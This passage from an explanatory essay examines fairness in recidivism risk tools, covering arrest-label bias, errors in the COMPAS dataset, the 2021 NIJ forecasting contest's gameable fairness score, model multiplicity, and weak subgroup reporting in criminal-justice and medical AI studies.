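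Biased arrests can also make a useful-looking input harmful. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel in which two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Crimes there are more likely to lead to an arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer of them and is less likely to offend again. But the heavy policing also makes a new arrest more likely. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would improve its predictions of rearrest but worsen its predictions of crime.

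Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated how unrecorded reoffending would change the conclusions about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that arrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed some by white defendants. If another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the two groups would have had the same true reoffending rate, but the racial gaps in error rates would have remained. For most ways of dividing these defendants between high and low ratings, the gaps would have been larger than the ones ProPublica reported.

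The main defence of COMPAS was based on its calibration, which was fragile. If 7% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test no matter how those defendants were spread across the scores. It failed a second test when 20 white defendants were relabelled as reoffenders. This was a worst case, because all 20 had a score of 8, where the racial difference was already largest. Failing a significance test doesn't mean that the miscalibration is large, but the result shows that COMPAS could be calibrated for arrests without being calibrated for crimes.

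Label bias can also make a tool look biased when it is not. Using sentencing data from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score that seemed to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. The apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, which would be 7% of all white reoffenders.

### The case for using violent crime

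Some researchers try to avoid these problems by testing risk tools only on arrests for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons to think this label is less distorted. Police have less discretion over whether to make these arrests. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest data. Earlier studies found that police arrested Black violent offenders less often than white ones, the opposite of what critics of arrest data would expect.

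They then examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, with each person recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
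| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Most of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the state's recorded assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. They cannot separate these two explanations with their data.

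These figures are evidence against the claim that violent arrests generally exaggerate offending by Black people. They also suggest that the results of the earlier COMPAS calculations could be reversed for violent crime, with more undetected reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones.

However, the figures do not make violent arrest an accurate label. A tool trained on records from both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate the risk of people with characteristics common in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk of anyone likely to commit rape, since only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the relationship between race and arrest changed direction depending on which incidents they included. Arrest rates that are equal on average could therefore hide large differences between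 particular kinds of offenders.

The arrest rates are uncertain. The records include only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some police agencies may also have left out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Most Hispanic people also appear in the data as white.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

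An arrest record may be wrong, but for people who stay in jail there is no record of what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes they can see.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 40 of them would reoffend if released. A judge notices things in court that the files omit, such as a threat against a witness, and detains 50 people, 30 of whom would have reoffended. Of the 50 people released, 10 reoffend. The recorded reoffending rate for defendants with this file is 20%, so a model trained on the records will predict 20%. A test on other released defendants will seem to confirm the prediction. But if a court relied on the model and released all 100, 40 would reoffend instead of the predicted 20.

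The same problem can distort comparisons between groups. If judges are stricter with one group and release only its safest members, the records will make that group look safer than it is. If judges instead detain its members more or less at random, the records will not have this bias, but they will still omit the people who were jailed unnecessarily, so a false positive rate calculated from released defendants cannot count them.

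Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kallus and Zhou of the "residual unfairness" that can result. An adjustment that equalizes groups' error rates among people whose outcomes are known may leave those rates unequal in the population the tool will assess. The rearrest rates that Blomberg and colleagues found for COMPAS have the same limitation because they cover only people Broward County released.

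### Errors in the COMPAS data

ProPublica's published data became a standard benchmark for researchers who design fair algorithms, but few of them checked how the journalists had prepared it. The economist Matias Barenstein checked it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates on which defendants received their COMPAS scores.

The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica correctly removed people assessed after that date who had not reoffended. But it kept the 998 who had, so the file included reoffenders but no non-reoffenders from the same period. Removing them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216, and the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

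| | Black defendants, original | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, original | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

The correction removes only reoffenders, so the false positive rates cannot change. The false negative rates barely change because the 998 extra reoffenders had about the same mix of high and low ratings as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

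The correction changes Northpointe's preferred figures more. In the corrected data, 45% of Black defendants and 51% of white defendants with medium or high scores did not reoffend, compared with 37% and 41% before the correction. Northpointe and the academic critics of ProPublica both reanalysed the file without noticing the error. A model trained on the uncorrected file will also tend to predict too much reoffending.

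Correcting the cutoff does not make the file a good benchmark. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao et al., 2021) argues that pretrial risk assessment datasets contain many measurement errors and biases, and that researchers often use them without considering how courts work. A researcher might report that a new algorithm has a smaller gap in false positive rates than an older one on the COMPAS data. This would show that the new algorithm better satisfies a mathematical definition of fairness on those records, but not that it would treat defendants more fairly, because that also depends on what the arrests measure and what judges do with the scores.

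### Whether models amplify the bias

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use the COMPAS data to argue that common models amplify the racial bias in their data, and that correcting this bias need not reduce the accuracy that matters. With the second claim, they respond to earlier estimates of what would be lost by requiring fairness in Broward County.

They first used three methods to test whether race affects COMPAS scores. One gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups, another matched Black people with similar people of other races, and the third, a causal forest, used many decision trees to make similar comparisons. They report that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and conclude that race caused the difference.

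As with ProPublica's regression on race, the result may include the effects of missing factors. The article says it controls for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no measure of it. The list covers age, sex, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and a few administrative details. COMPAS gives higher scores to people with longer records, and all three methods lack that information, so their agreement is weak support for the result.

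To test for bias amplification, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on what they call the COMPAS training dataset. Its outcome variable is the score that COMPAS gave each person, so the regression learned to imitate COMPAS rather than predict arrests. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions.

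A yes-or-no prediction can widen a gap in this way even when the underlying probabilities are correct. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, and that a model knows only which group a person belongs to. If it predicts the more likely score for each person, it will predict high scores for everyone in the first group and low scores for everyone in the second. If it reports probabilities of 60% and 40% instead, the gap will stay the same. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about turning probabilities into categories, but it does not measure whether COMPAS amplified the bias in arrest records. That would require comparing the scores with the data Northpointe used to develop them.

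The article also attributes 20.58% of the bias in the predictions to the model and the rest to the data, but 20.58% is the increase relative to the original bias. On the article's own measure, that increase makes up about 17% of the final bias.

### Whether correcting it has a cost

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then applied two fairness constraints. Demographic parity requires a model to rate equal shares of each group low risk, and equalized odds requires equal error rates. They checked the results against two-year rearrest in data with Barenstein's correction. The table combines their published counts for 621 Black people and 623 others, 441 of whom were rearrested.

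| | Before demographic parity | After demographic parity | Before equalized odds | After equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Rated high risk, not rearrested | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Rated low risk, rearrested | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Accuracy for rearrest | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The model with demographic parity treated the groups alike by rating almost everyone low risk. It still rated only 14 Black people and 9 others high risk. Its accuracy was barely better than the 64.5% achieved by rating everyone low risk, so it would be of little use to a court.

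The equalized odds result is more favourable to their argument, since accuracy hardly changed. But the model made 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives, which almost cancel out in the accuracy figure. The error rates also remained unequal. Among people who were not rearrested, the new model rated 7.5% of Black people and 2.7% of others high risk, probably because the constraint applied to COMPAS scores, not rearrests. The accuracy figures are also surprising, because COMPAS and other researchers' simpler models were all about 65% to 67% accurate on similar data.

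Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that missed rearrests are a poor measure of harm to society, because courts want to prevent violent crime and many rearrests are for minor offences. They also argue that, because police arrest Black people too readily, a constraint that lowers Black people's risk ratings could correct the error in the label. They say the constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects no more than the actual bias in arrests.

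The first part of this answer is strong. Releasing someone who is later arrested for drug possession may do the public little harm, so counting all missed rearrests exaggerates the danger. ProPublica's data record violent reoffending separately, but the article does not report how many of the missed rearrests were for violence.

The second part depends on how arrests are biased. If police arrest innocent Black people, or arrest Black people for conduct that they ignore in others, lowering Black people's ratings may be a reasonable correction. But if police mainly miss crimes by white people, the Black people they arrest may still have offended, and the right correction would be to raise white people's ratings. The constraints did not do this. With demographic parity, missed rearrests also rose among people who were not Black, from 124 to 171 out of 179.

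The evidence on the size of the bias is also disputed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Lantz and Wenger for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people as white people for an offence. According to Fogliato and colleagues, however, Lantz and Wenger found that violent incidents were less likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was Black, and that Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested only when Black and white people had offended together.

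Without a separate measure of offending, we cannot tell whether the fairness constraints made the predictions of crime better or worse. But the experiment does show that lower accuracy in predicting rearrest is not enough to prove that the constraints make the public less safe.

The article reports similar results from an earlier study of US mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. The label was whether a lender had approved the application, so a model trained on it would learn any bias in past decisions. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while overall accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Lower accuracy here means that the model's decisions matched past lenders' decisions less often, and those lenders may have been wrong to reject some of these applicants. Because rejected applicants never received the loans,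 there is no record of how many would have repaid them.

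## A forecasting contest that scored fairness: the US Justice Department's challenge of 2021

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Justice Department, held a contest to predict which people on parole would reoffend. The official call for entries, *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, listed 114 prizes worth $723,000 in total. Most rewarded accuracy alone, and the rest rewarded accuracy combined with similar false positive rates for Black and white people. At least two teams won fairness prizes with forecasts that rated nobody as high risk.

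### The parole data and the prizes

The data covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. Entrants received full records for 18,028 of them, including whether they were arrested again for a felony or misdemeanour within three years. The institute withheld the outcomes of the other 7,807. It included only people recorded as Black or white, because the other groups were so small that their members might have been identifiable.

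Entrants estimated each person's probability of arrest in the first year after release, then in the second, then in the third. After each round, the institute removed the people arrested that year. Among men in the test data, the base rate was 31% in the first year, 25% in the second and 21% in the third. From the second round, entrants could also use information about each person's time on parole, such as employment and drug tests.

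Accuracy prizes went to the entries with the lowest Brier scores for men, for women and for the average of the two. Students, small teams and large businesses competed separately for these prizes but together for the fairness prizes, which had separate rankings for men and women.

### The scoring formula

The institute scored fairness as follows, with higher scores being better:

Fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|)

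A forecast of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of arrest. The institute chose to measure false positives because people wrongly rated as high risk may face excessive supervision, which can lead to worse outcomes. Joel Hunt, one of the organisers, told entrants that the institute was not endorsing these as "necessarily the correct metrics", according to the *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Webinar Transcript*.

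Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.192. Among people with no new arrest, it wrongly flags 4.8% of Black people and 3.0% of white people. Its fairness score is 0.808 × 0.982, or 0.793. The developer then changes every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. The model now flags nobody, so both false positive rates are zero and the penalty disappears. The score rises to about 0.808, although the model now misses everyone who goes on to be arrested.

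The change hardly affects the Brier score. For people with a true risk of 60%, the average squared error is 0.24 with a forecast of 0.6 and 0.25 with a forecast of 0.4999. If a tenth of the population had that risk, capping their forecasts would raise the Brier score by 0.001. The gap of 1.8 percentage points in false positive rates had lowered the model's contest score by about 0.015.

A forecast could also avoid the penalty by using race and nothing else. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes simple models that the institute's researchers built for comparison. One gave every Black person a first-year risk of 31.0% and every white person 28.2%. It received no penalty because neither figure reached 50%.

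### Mohler and Porter's comparison

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, tested several ways to raise the fairness score. They fitted models to 9,000 people from the training data and tested them on the rest, using arrests in the first year. Some of the models were ordinary regressions or boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Others took fairness into account:

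- A regression with a penalty if Black and white people without a new arrest had different average scores.
- A regression whose coefficients an optimiser adjusted to maximise the contest's own formula.
- "Shrinkage", which lowered the scores of Black people above the threshold.
- "Truncation", which capped everyone's score just below the threshold.

The table gives results from *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* (Porter and Mohler, 2022) at the contest's threshold and at a lower one.

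| Method | FPR at 0.5, Black / white | Fairness score at 0.5 | FPR at 0.3, Black / white | Fairness score at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.8% / 3.0% | 0.793 | 48.5% / 35.4% | 0.702 |
| Logistic regression | 6.7% / 4.2% | 0.787 | 43.0% / 30.3% | 0.706 |
| Boosted trees | 4.5% / 3.0% | 0.796 | 47.2% / 37.7% | 0.731 |
| Regression with fairness penalty | 4.3% / 2.6% | 0.794 | 47.8% / 37.7% | 0.725 |
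| Direct optimisation | 3.5% / 2.1% | 0.796 | 43.4% / 42.8% | 0.795 |
| Linear regression with shrinkage | 3.4% / 3.0% | 0.804 | 36.9% / 35.4% | 0.795 |
| Linear regression with truncation | 0% / 0% | 0.808 | 0% / 0% | 0.798 |

At the contest's threshold, every method had a Brier score of 0.192 or 0.193, and truncation scored at least as well on fairness as the alternatives. Mohler and Porter concluded that the formula encouraged "trivial solutions that forecast no one will recidivate". Such forecasts would be useless to a parole agency that wanted to find the people who most needed support.

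Even a forecast that used no information about individuals would have done reasonably well. Giving all these people the base rate of 29.8% produces a Brier score of about 0.209 and no penalty, for a fairness score of 0.791, about the same as logistic regression's.

The 0.5 threshold also hid a large racial gap. At 0.3, close to the base rate, the linear regression had a false positive rate of 48.5% for Black people and 35.4% for white people. Base rates explain less of this gap than they did for COMPAS. If the model's PPV and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates would have raised the Black false positive rate to only about 40%.

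Porter and Mohler suggest that a threshold near 0.3 might have led entrants to work harder on fairness. That threshold would have made the penalty larger, but truncation still did at least as well as any other method there. They also write that they would not have used truncation if the penalty had applied to false negatives. But truncation would have avoided that penalty too, since both groups would have had a false negative rate of 100%.

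One team truncated its forecasts for women and placed first, third and second for fairness in the contest's three rounds. It left its first-year forecasts for men unchanged, and a gap of 0.67 percentage points in false positive rates lowered the score for those forecasts from 0.8085 to 0.8032. The fifth-place score, the lowest to win a prize, was 0.8064.

### The account of a prize-winning team

Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, who competed as MCHawks, used the same method. They explain in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022) that they capped every forecast below 0.5. The National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* list them among the fairness winners for both men and women in each of the first two rounds. Their second-round forecasts also took first place for accuracy among small teams, for men and on average, so capping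 had not reduced accuracy enough to prevent the same forecasts from winning both kinds of prize.

They had first tried including the fairness score when training their models. This worked on the training data, but on new data it did no better than capping. They attribute this to chance, since very few women had forecasts above 0.5. In their example, a model flags ten white and ten Black women, and six of the white women and eight of the Black women are arrested. They describe this as a 20-point difference in false positive rates, but it is a difference in PPV. The first-year test data included 481 white and 261 Black women without a new arrest, so both false positive rates in the example would be about 0.8%.

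Their concern about chance is still sound. If the two rates were equal, wrongly flagging one more Black woman would lower the fairness score by about 0.003. First and fifth place in that category were less than 0.004 apart.

Circo and Wheeler also object to the 0.5 threshold. In a July 2021 blog post, *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, Wheeler wrote that the institute's choice "does not make sense in practice". At 0.5, their second-year model would have missed nearly 84% of the people who were arrested, compared with 66% at 0.35, where the false positive rate would have been 13%. Circo and Wheeler argue that an agency should choose a threshold based on how much harm each type of error does, or on how many people it can supervise intensively.

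They propose a different formula, in which lower scores are better:

Score = Brier score + λ × (gap in false positive rates)

With their suggested λ of 0.1, a gap of 1.8 percentage points would worsen the score by 0.0018, about an eighth of its effect in the contest. Random differences between small groups would then have less influence on who won. But truncation would probably still improve scores. By Porter and Mohler's figures, the linear regression would score about 0.194 without truncation and 0.192 with it.

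### The institute's reading of the results

White and colleagues compared the winners with simple models based on age, sex and race. The table gives Brier scores for men.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% forecast for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best demographic model | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Best contest entry | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |

The best entries had 9% to 17% less error than the best demographic model. Brier scores also fell from year to year for the simple models, because arrests became less common among the people who remained.

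White and colleagues report that 50 of the 57 first-year entries for men had a fairness penalty. The penalty averaged 0.0183 among those 50 entries, but only 0.0008 among the winners that had one. In its summary of the contest, the National Institute of Justice took the winners' smaller penalties to suggest that "as the accuracies of models improved, so did model fairness".

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the institute chose the winners using a score that included the penalty. Winners would therefore tend to have small penalties even if accuracy and fairness were unrelated. Some winners had also capped their forecasts. A better test would compare accurate and inaccurate entries at a threshold where every entry flagged many people.

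### The ACLU's critique

Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its New York affiliate published a broader critique, *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023). They point out that the institute gave no reason for the 0.5 threshold, and that six winning papers criticized it for producing almost no false positives. They also object to the use of arrest as the label.

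They also object to two of the inputs, a risk score and a supervision level that Georgia assigned at the start of parole. The state had designed the risk score to predict arrest. People at a higher supervision level see their parole officers more often, so officers have more chances to discover violations. A model could then learn to predict arrests that closer supervision had helped to cause. This is plausible, but the critique does not estimate how many arrests came about this way.

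The evidence is stronger for *data leakage*, where the inputs contain information about the outcome that a real forecaster would not have. The employment and drug-test figures covered a person's whole time on parole, or the period up to a new arrest, so a forecast for the second year could use information from the third. Porter and Mohler found that nobody with missing employment figures had a new arrest, so they set the forecasts for 274 such people in the test data to zero. A winning team from the software company SAS concluded that leaked information explained the performance of every top model, and advised against using any of them for real decisions.

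Jegede and colleagues found that seven of the 26 winning papers questioned the reliability or usefulness of the results. They wrote that the institute had not discussed the leak publicly. The institute did so in January 2025, in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that "leakiness" may have made some inputs look more important than they are.

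### Choosing between equally accurate models

A better contest would require every model to flag the same number of people, such as the number of places in an intensive supervision programme, so that nobody could win by flagging no one. The organisers could also treat very small differences in accuracy as ties and break them using the gap in error rates.

The 2025 synthesis supports the idea of ties. It finds no practical difference in accuracy between the winning models and suggests that an agency could consider fairness without a "drastic reduction in accuracy". The evidence is strongest for the first year, when the best winning Brier score for men was only 1.1% lower than the worst. In the second year the difference was 8.5%, though the leak may have contributed to this gap.

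The synthesis cites a 2022 paper by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas on *model multiplicity*, which occurs when many models are about equally accurate but make different predictions. Two models that each make 100 mistakes may make them about different people, so one may have a much larger racial gap than the other. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia uses to assess people in prison.

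Porter and Mohler's entry shows how easily such models arise. They fitted their second-year models 200 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The Brier score for women varied by about 0.002, but among women with an average forecast above 0.5, the highest and lowest forecasts for the same person typically differed by more than 10 percentage points. Some people would therefore have been rated high risk by one version and low risk by another.

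In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and a different group of colleagues argue from multiplicity that organisations using algorithms for housing, employment and credit should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. In their view, an equally accurate alternative almost always exists, but a developer is unlikely to find it without looking.

Porter and Mohler's results at the 0.3 threshold are a small test of this claim. Dividing each fairness score by its penalty factor gives the approximate Brier score.

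| Method | Gap in false positive rates | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 13.1 points | 0.192 |
| Boosted trees | 9.5 points | 0.192 |
| Linear regression with shrinkage | 1.5 points | 0.193 |
| Direct optimisation | 0.6 points | 0.200 |

Choosing boosted trees over linear regression would have reduced the gap by 3.6 points without reducing accuracy, though part of that reduction could be due to chance. Shrinkage nearly closed the gap with little loss of accuracy, but only by lowering Black people's scores and leaving white people's unchanged. A US court would probably examine that as strictly as it would separate thresholds by race. Direct optimisation closed the gap by wrongly flagging fewer Black people and more white people. It also lost nearly half of the regression's improvement over assigning everyone the base rate.

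An agency that compares many models this way should choose a model using one set of data and measure its gap again on another, because the smallest gap among dozens of candidates is probably partly luck. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) later used the Georgia data to test whether racial differences are statistically significant.

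## What published studies report and leave out, 2019 to 2026

Entrants in the US contest had to consider false positive rates because some prizes depended on them. Researchers who publish a risk model in a journal rarely face such a requirement. Many report one overall score, and people who write literature reviews then collect and average those scores. A finding about bias can disappear in the process, as happened with a study of young offenders in Spain.

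### Young offenders in Catalonia

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) compared machine learning with SAVRY, a structured assessment of the risk that a young person will be violent. A professional rates 24 risk factors, such as past violence, as low, moderate or high, and notes whether six protective factors are present. The ratings add up to a total score, but the professional makes the final judgement. The study covered 855 people who had offended between the ages of 12 and 17 and finished a sentence in Catalonia in 2010. The outcome to predict was whether they were rearrested by the end of 2015.

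The best models had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the SAVRY total and 0.66 for the professionals' final judgement. Models that used only the SAVRY items reached 0.66, so most of the improvement came from adding demographic details and criminal history. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were trained to predict any rearrest, while SAVRY is designed to predict violence.

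Tolan and colleagues compared groups on three measures: the share of people rated high risk, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Among people who did not reoffend, the models rated foreigners high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. The models also wrongly flagged men more often than women, and with demographic inputs they missed a larger share of the women who reoffended than of the men. The gaps by nationality and sex were much smaller for the SAVRY total.

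Base rates in these data were 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards, and 40% for men and 20% for women. The identity that links PPV to error rates implies that a model with the same PPV and false negative rate for both nationality groups would have a false positive rate 1.8 times as high for foreigners as for Spaniards. The same calculation gives a ratio of 2.7 for men relative to women. The models' gap for foreigners is therefore about what one would expect from any tool whose high-risk ratings are equally likely to be correct in both groups.

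SAVRY avoided most of this gap because foreigners scored on average only about one point higher than Spaniards, out of a maximum of 48. The same rating must then correspond to different reoffending rates in the two groups. If SAVRY flagged 60% of reoffenders and 40% of other people in each group, 56% of flagged foreigners would reoffend, compared with 41% of flagged Spaniards. Tolan and colleagues describe SAVRY as "in general fair", which holds for the measures they published but would probably not hold for predictive parity. They also found an exception on their own measures, as both the SAVRY total and the professionals wrongly flagged young people from the Maghreb more often than Spaniards.

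Removing sex and nationality from the inputs would not have solved the problem. The models that used only SAVRY items had neither, yet they still treated Maghrebi defendants worse than Spaniards on all three measures. The researchers also warn that stricter policing of a minority could have inflated its rearrest rate.

### The same study in a literature review

Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, reviewed research on predicting recidivism. They found 63 different papers, read 30 in full and kept 12. To be included, a paper had to report accuracy or AUC, and its main purpose could not be to reduce a model's bias. The second rule excluded 14 papers.

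The review excluded papers about correcting bias, which were the most likely to contain error rates by group. This limited what the review could find, though nobody designed the rule to hide anything, and someone comparing prediction methods may have good reason to set aside papers with a different aim.

Travaini and colleagues include Tolan and colleagues' study and list its result as an AUC of 0.71. They note that machine learning outperformed SAVRY and that sex and ethnicity were among the most important inputs, but they leave out the higher false positive rate for foreigners. They also include Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo's study of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. That study has "algorithmic fairness" in its title, but they list its result as an AUC of 0.78.

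Travaini and colleagues conclude that every method performed well, with a mean accuracy of 0.81 and a mean AUC of 0.74. Accuracy ranges from 0.65 to 0.96, and the highest figures come from two studies of sexual recidivism that used Dutch criminal records. The AUCs in those studies were only 0.73 and 0.77. The review does not give the base rate, but a rate of about 4% would explain the gap between accuracy and AUC, because predicting that nobody reoffends would then be 96% accurate.

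A model with these figures may still be useful, but its accuracy is not evidence of that. Suppose that 4% of people reoffend and that a model has an AUC of 0.75, with scores that follow a bell curve among both reoffenders and others. If officials flagged the riskiest 10%, they would catch about a third of the reoffenders, and about one in seven flagged people would reoffend. Accuracy would fall to 89%, so by that measure the model would look worse once officials used it to flag people.

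A rarer outcome raises accuracy whether or not the tool is better, so averaging accuracy across studies mixes differences between models with differences between outcomes. Travaini and colleagues found that accuracy was 0.03 higher in studies of a specific type of offence or offender, and took this as a sign that specialised tools have no clear advantage. They could not have detected an advantage by comparing accuracy in this way.

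The review also overstates how good the mean AUC is. Travaini and colleagues correctly explain that 0.5 means random prediction when they introduce the measure, but in the discussion they judge the mean of 0.74 on a scale from 0, "no predictability", to 1. A value of 0.74 is only about halfway from chance to a perfect ranking, though on that scale it seems to be three-quarters of the way. An AUC of 0 would mean that every reoffender scored below every non-reoffender, so reversing the scores would rank them perfectly.

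In their discussion, Travaini and colleagues mention the possibility of racial bias, call algorithmic unfairness a limitation and warn that opaque models could lead to discrimination. They recommend better data, transparent algorithms and common performance measures, but they do not recommend that researchers report those measures for each group.

### Violence prediction

Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, were more critical of a similar literature. They found 38 studies, published over more than 30 years, that described 40 models. Twenty-nine studies (76%) reported an AUC, and the other nine relied on accuracy or related measures. Only eight (21%) reported calibration, and three (8%) tested a model on people from another place or period. In one of those three, the AUC for violence within six months fell from 0.85 to 0.69 when the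 researchers applied the model elsewhere.

Many of the models had too little data. Half had fewer than ten violent cases for each input, although the guidance the reviewers followed recommends at least 20 for complex methods. One study reported an AUC of 0.91 from 67 inputs and 26 cases. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and do much worse on new people.

Using PROBAST, a tool for judging studies of prediction models, Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of the 38 studies as having a high risk of bias. They concluded that they could not recommend any of the models for use. In such reviews, "bias" means flaws in a study that could make its performance figures misleading, not unequal treatment of groups. Travaini and colleagues had rated nine of their 12 studies as low risk, but they used ROBIS, a tool for judging literature reviews.

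An AUC also doesn't show how often a flag is wrong, which depends heavily on the base rate and can differ between places with the same AUC. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates this for the COMPAS violence score. In Broward County, where the base rate was 17.3%, the PPV (the share of flags that are correct) was 47%. If the score separated people equally well in a place where 2% committed a violent offence, the PPV would be 8%, and a court would have to detain about 12 people to prevent one offence.

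Kozhevnikova and colleagues recorded each paper's sample demographics, setting, study design and model performance, including any calibration figures, but not results by group. Their review therefore doesn't show how many of the 38 studies tested models separately for women or for ethnic minorities. The omission matters because 88% of the 2.4 million participants were male, so a model could work badly for women without much effect on its overall score.

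### Medicine and public health

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies of 252 AI radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the total) also reported the product's performance for the same groups. Eight studies did so for race or ethnicity.

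Walston and colleagues found no clear sign that reporting of subgroup performance improved over time. The odds that a study reported it rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the data are consistent with anything from a 4% annual fall to a 13% annual rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were as likely as others to report it.

They also worked out how much an overall figure could hide. If a product detects 84% of cases and women make up 47% of them, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. This would happen if every missed case were a woman:

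Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / (group's share of cases)

For a group with 14% of the cases, the lowest possible figure is zero. Nothing suggests that the products come close to these limits, but a hospital that sees only the overall figure cannot rule them out.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 products approved in Japan. The product information gave no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them, although it did give figures for different makes of scanner for three. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

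*Machine Learning and Public Health* (Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab, 2025) reviewed 35 Dutch public health studies from 2021 to 2025. None reported errors by group, and 31 (89%) did not mention fairness. The sample came from the first 100 results of each of two Google Scholar searches, so it may not represent the field.

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) covers 45 widely cited papers on heart disease and COVID-19. None used a fairness metric such as equalized odds, but comparing AUCs by sex or race was "somewhat common". Readers who wanted to compare groups therefore had only AUCs, not error rates.

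The reviews counted different things, so their results do not combine into one percentage.

| Review | Studies or products | Results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of radiology products | 77 with patient numbers and performance |
| *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* | 20 radiology products in Japan | None by age, sex or ethnicity |
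| Altamirano and colleagues | 35 Dutch public health studies | No errors by group |
| *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* | 45 papers on heart disease and COVID-19 | No fairness metrics, some AUCs by sex or race |
| Travaini and colleagues | 12 recidivism studies | Not counted |
| Kozhevnikova and colleagues | 38 violence studies | Not counted |

The review *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* describes subgroup reporting as the weakest part of the evidence. It found only one tool with explicitly reported stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. Doctors already miss autism more often in girls, so a tool tested mainly on boys could repeat the error.

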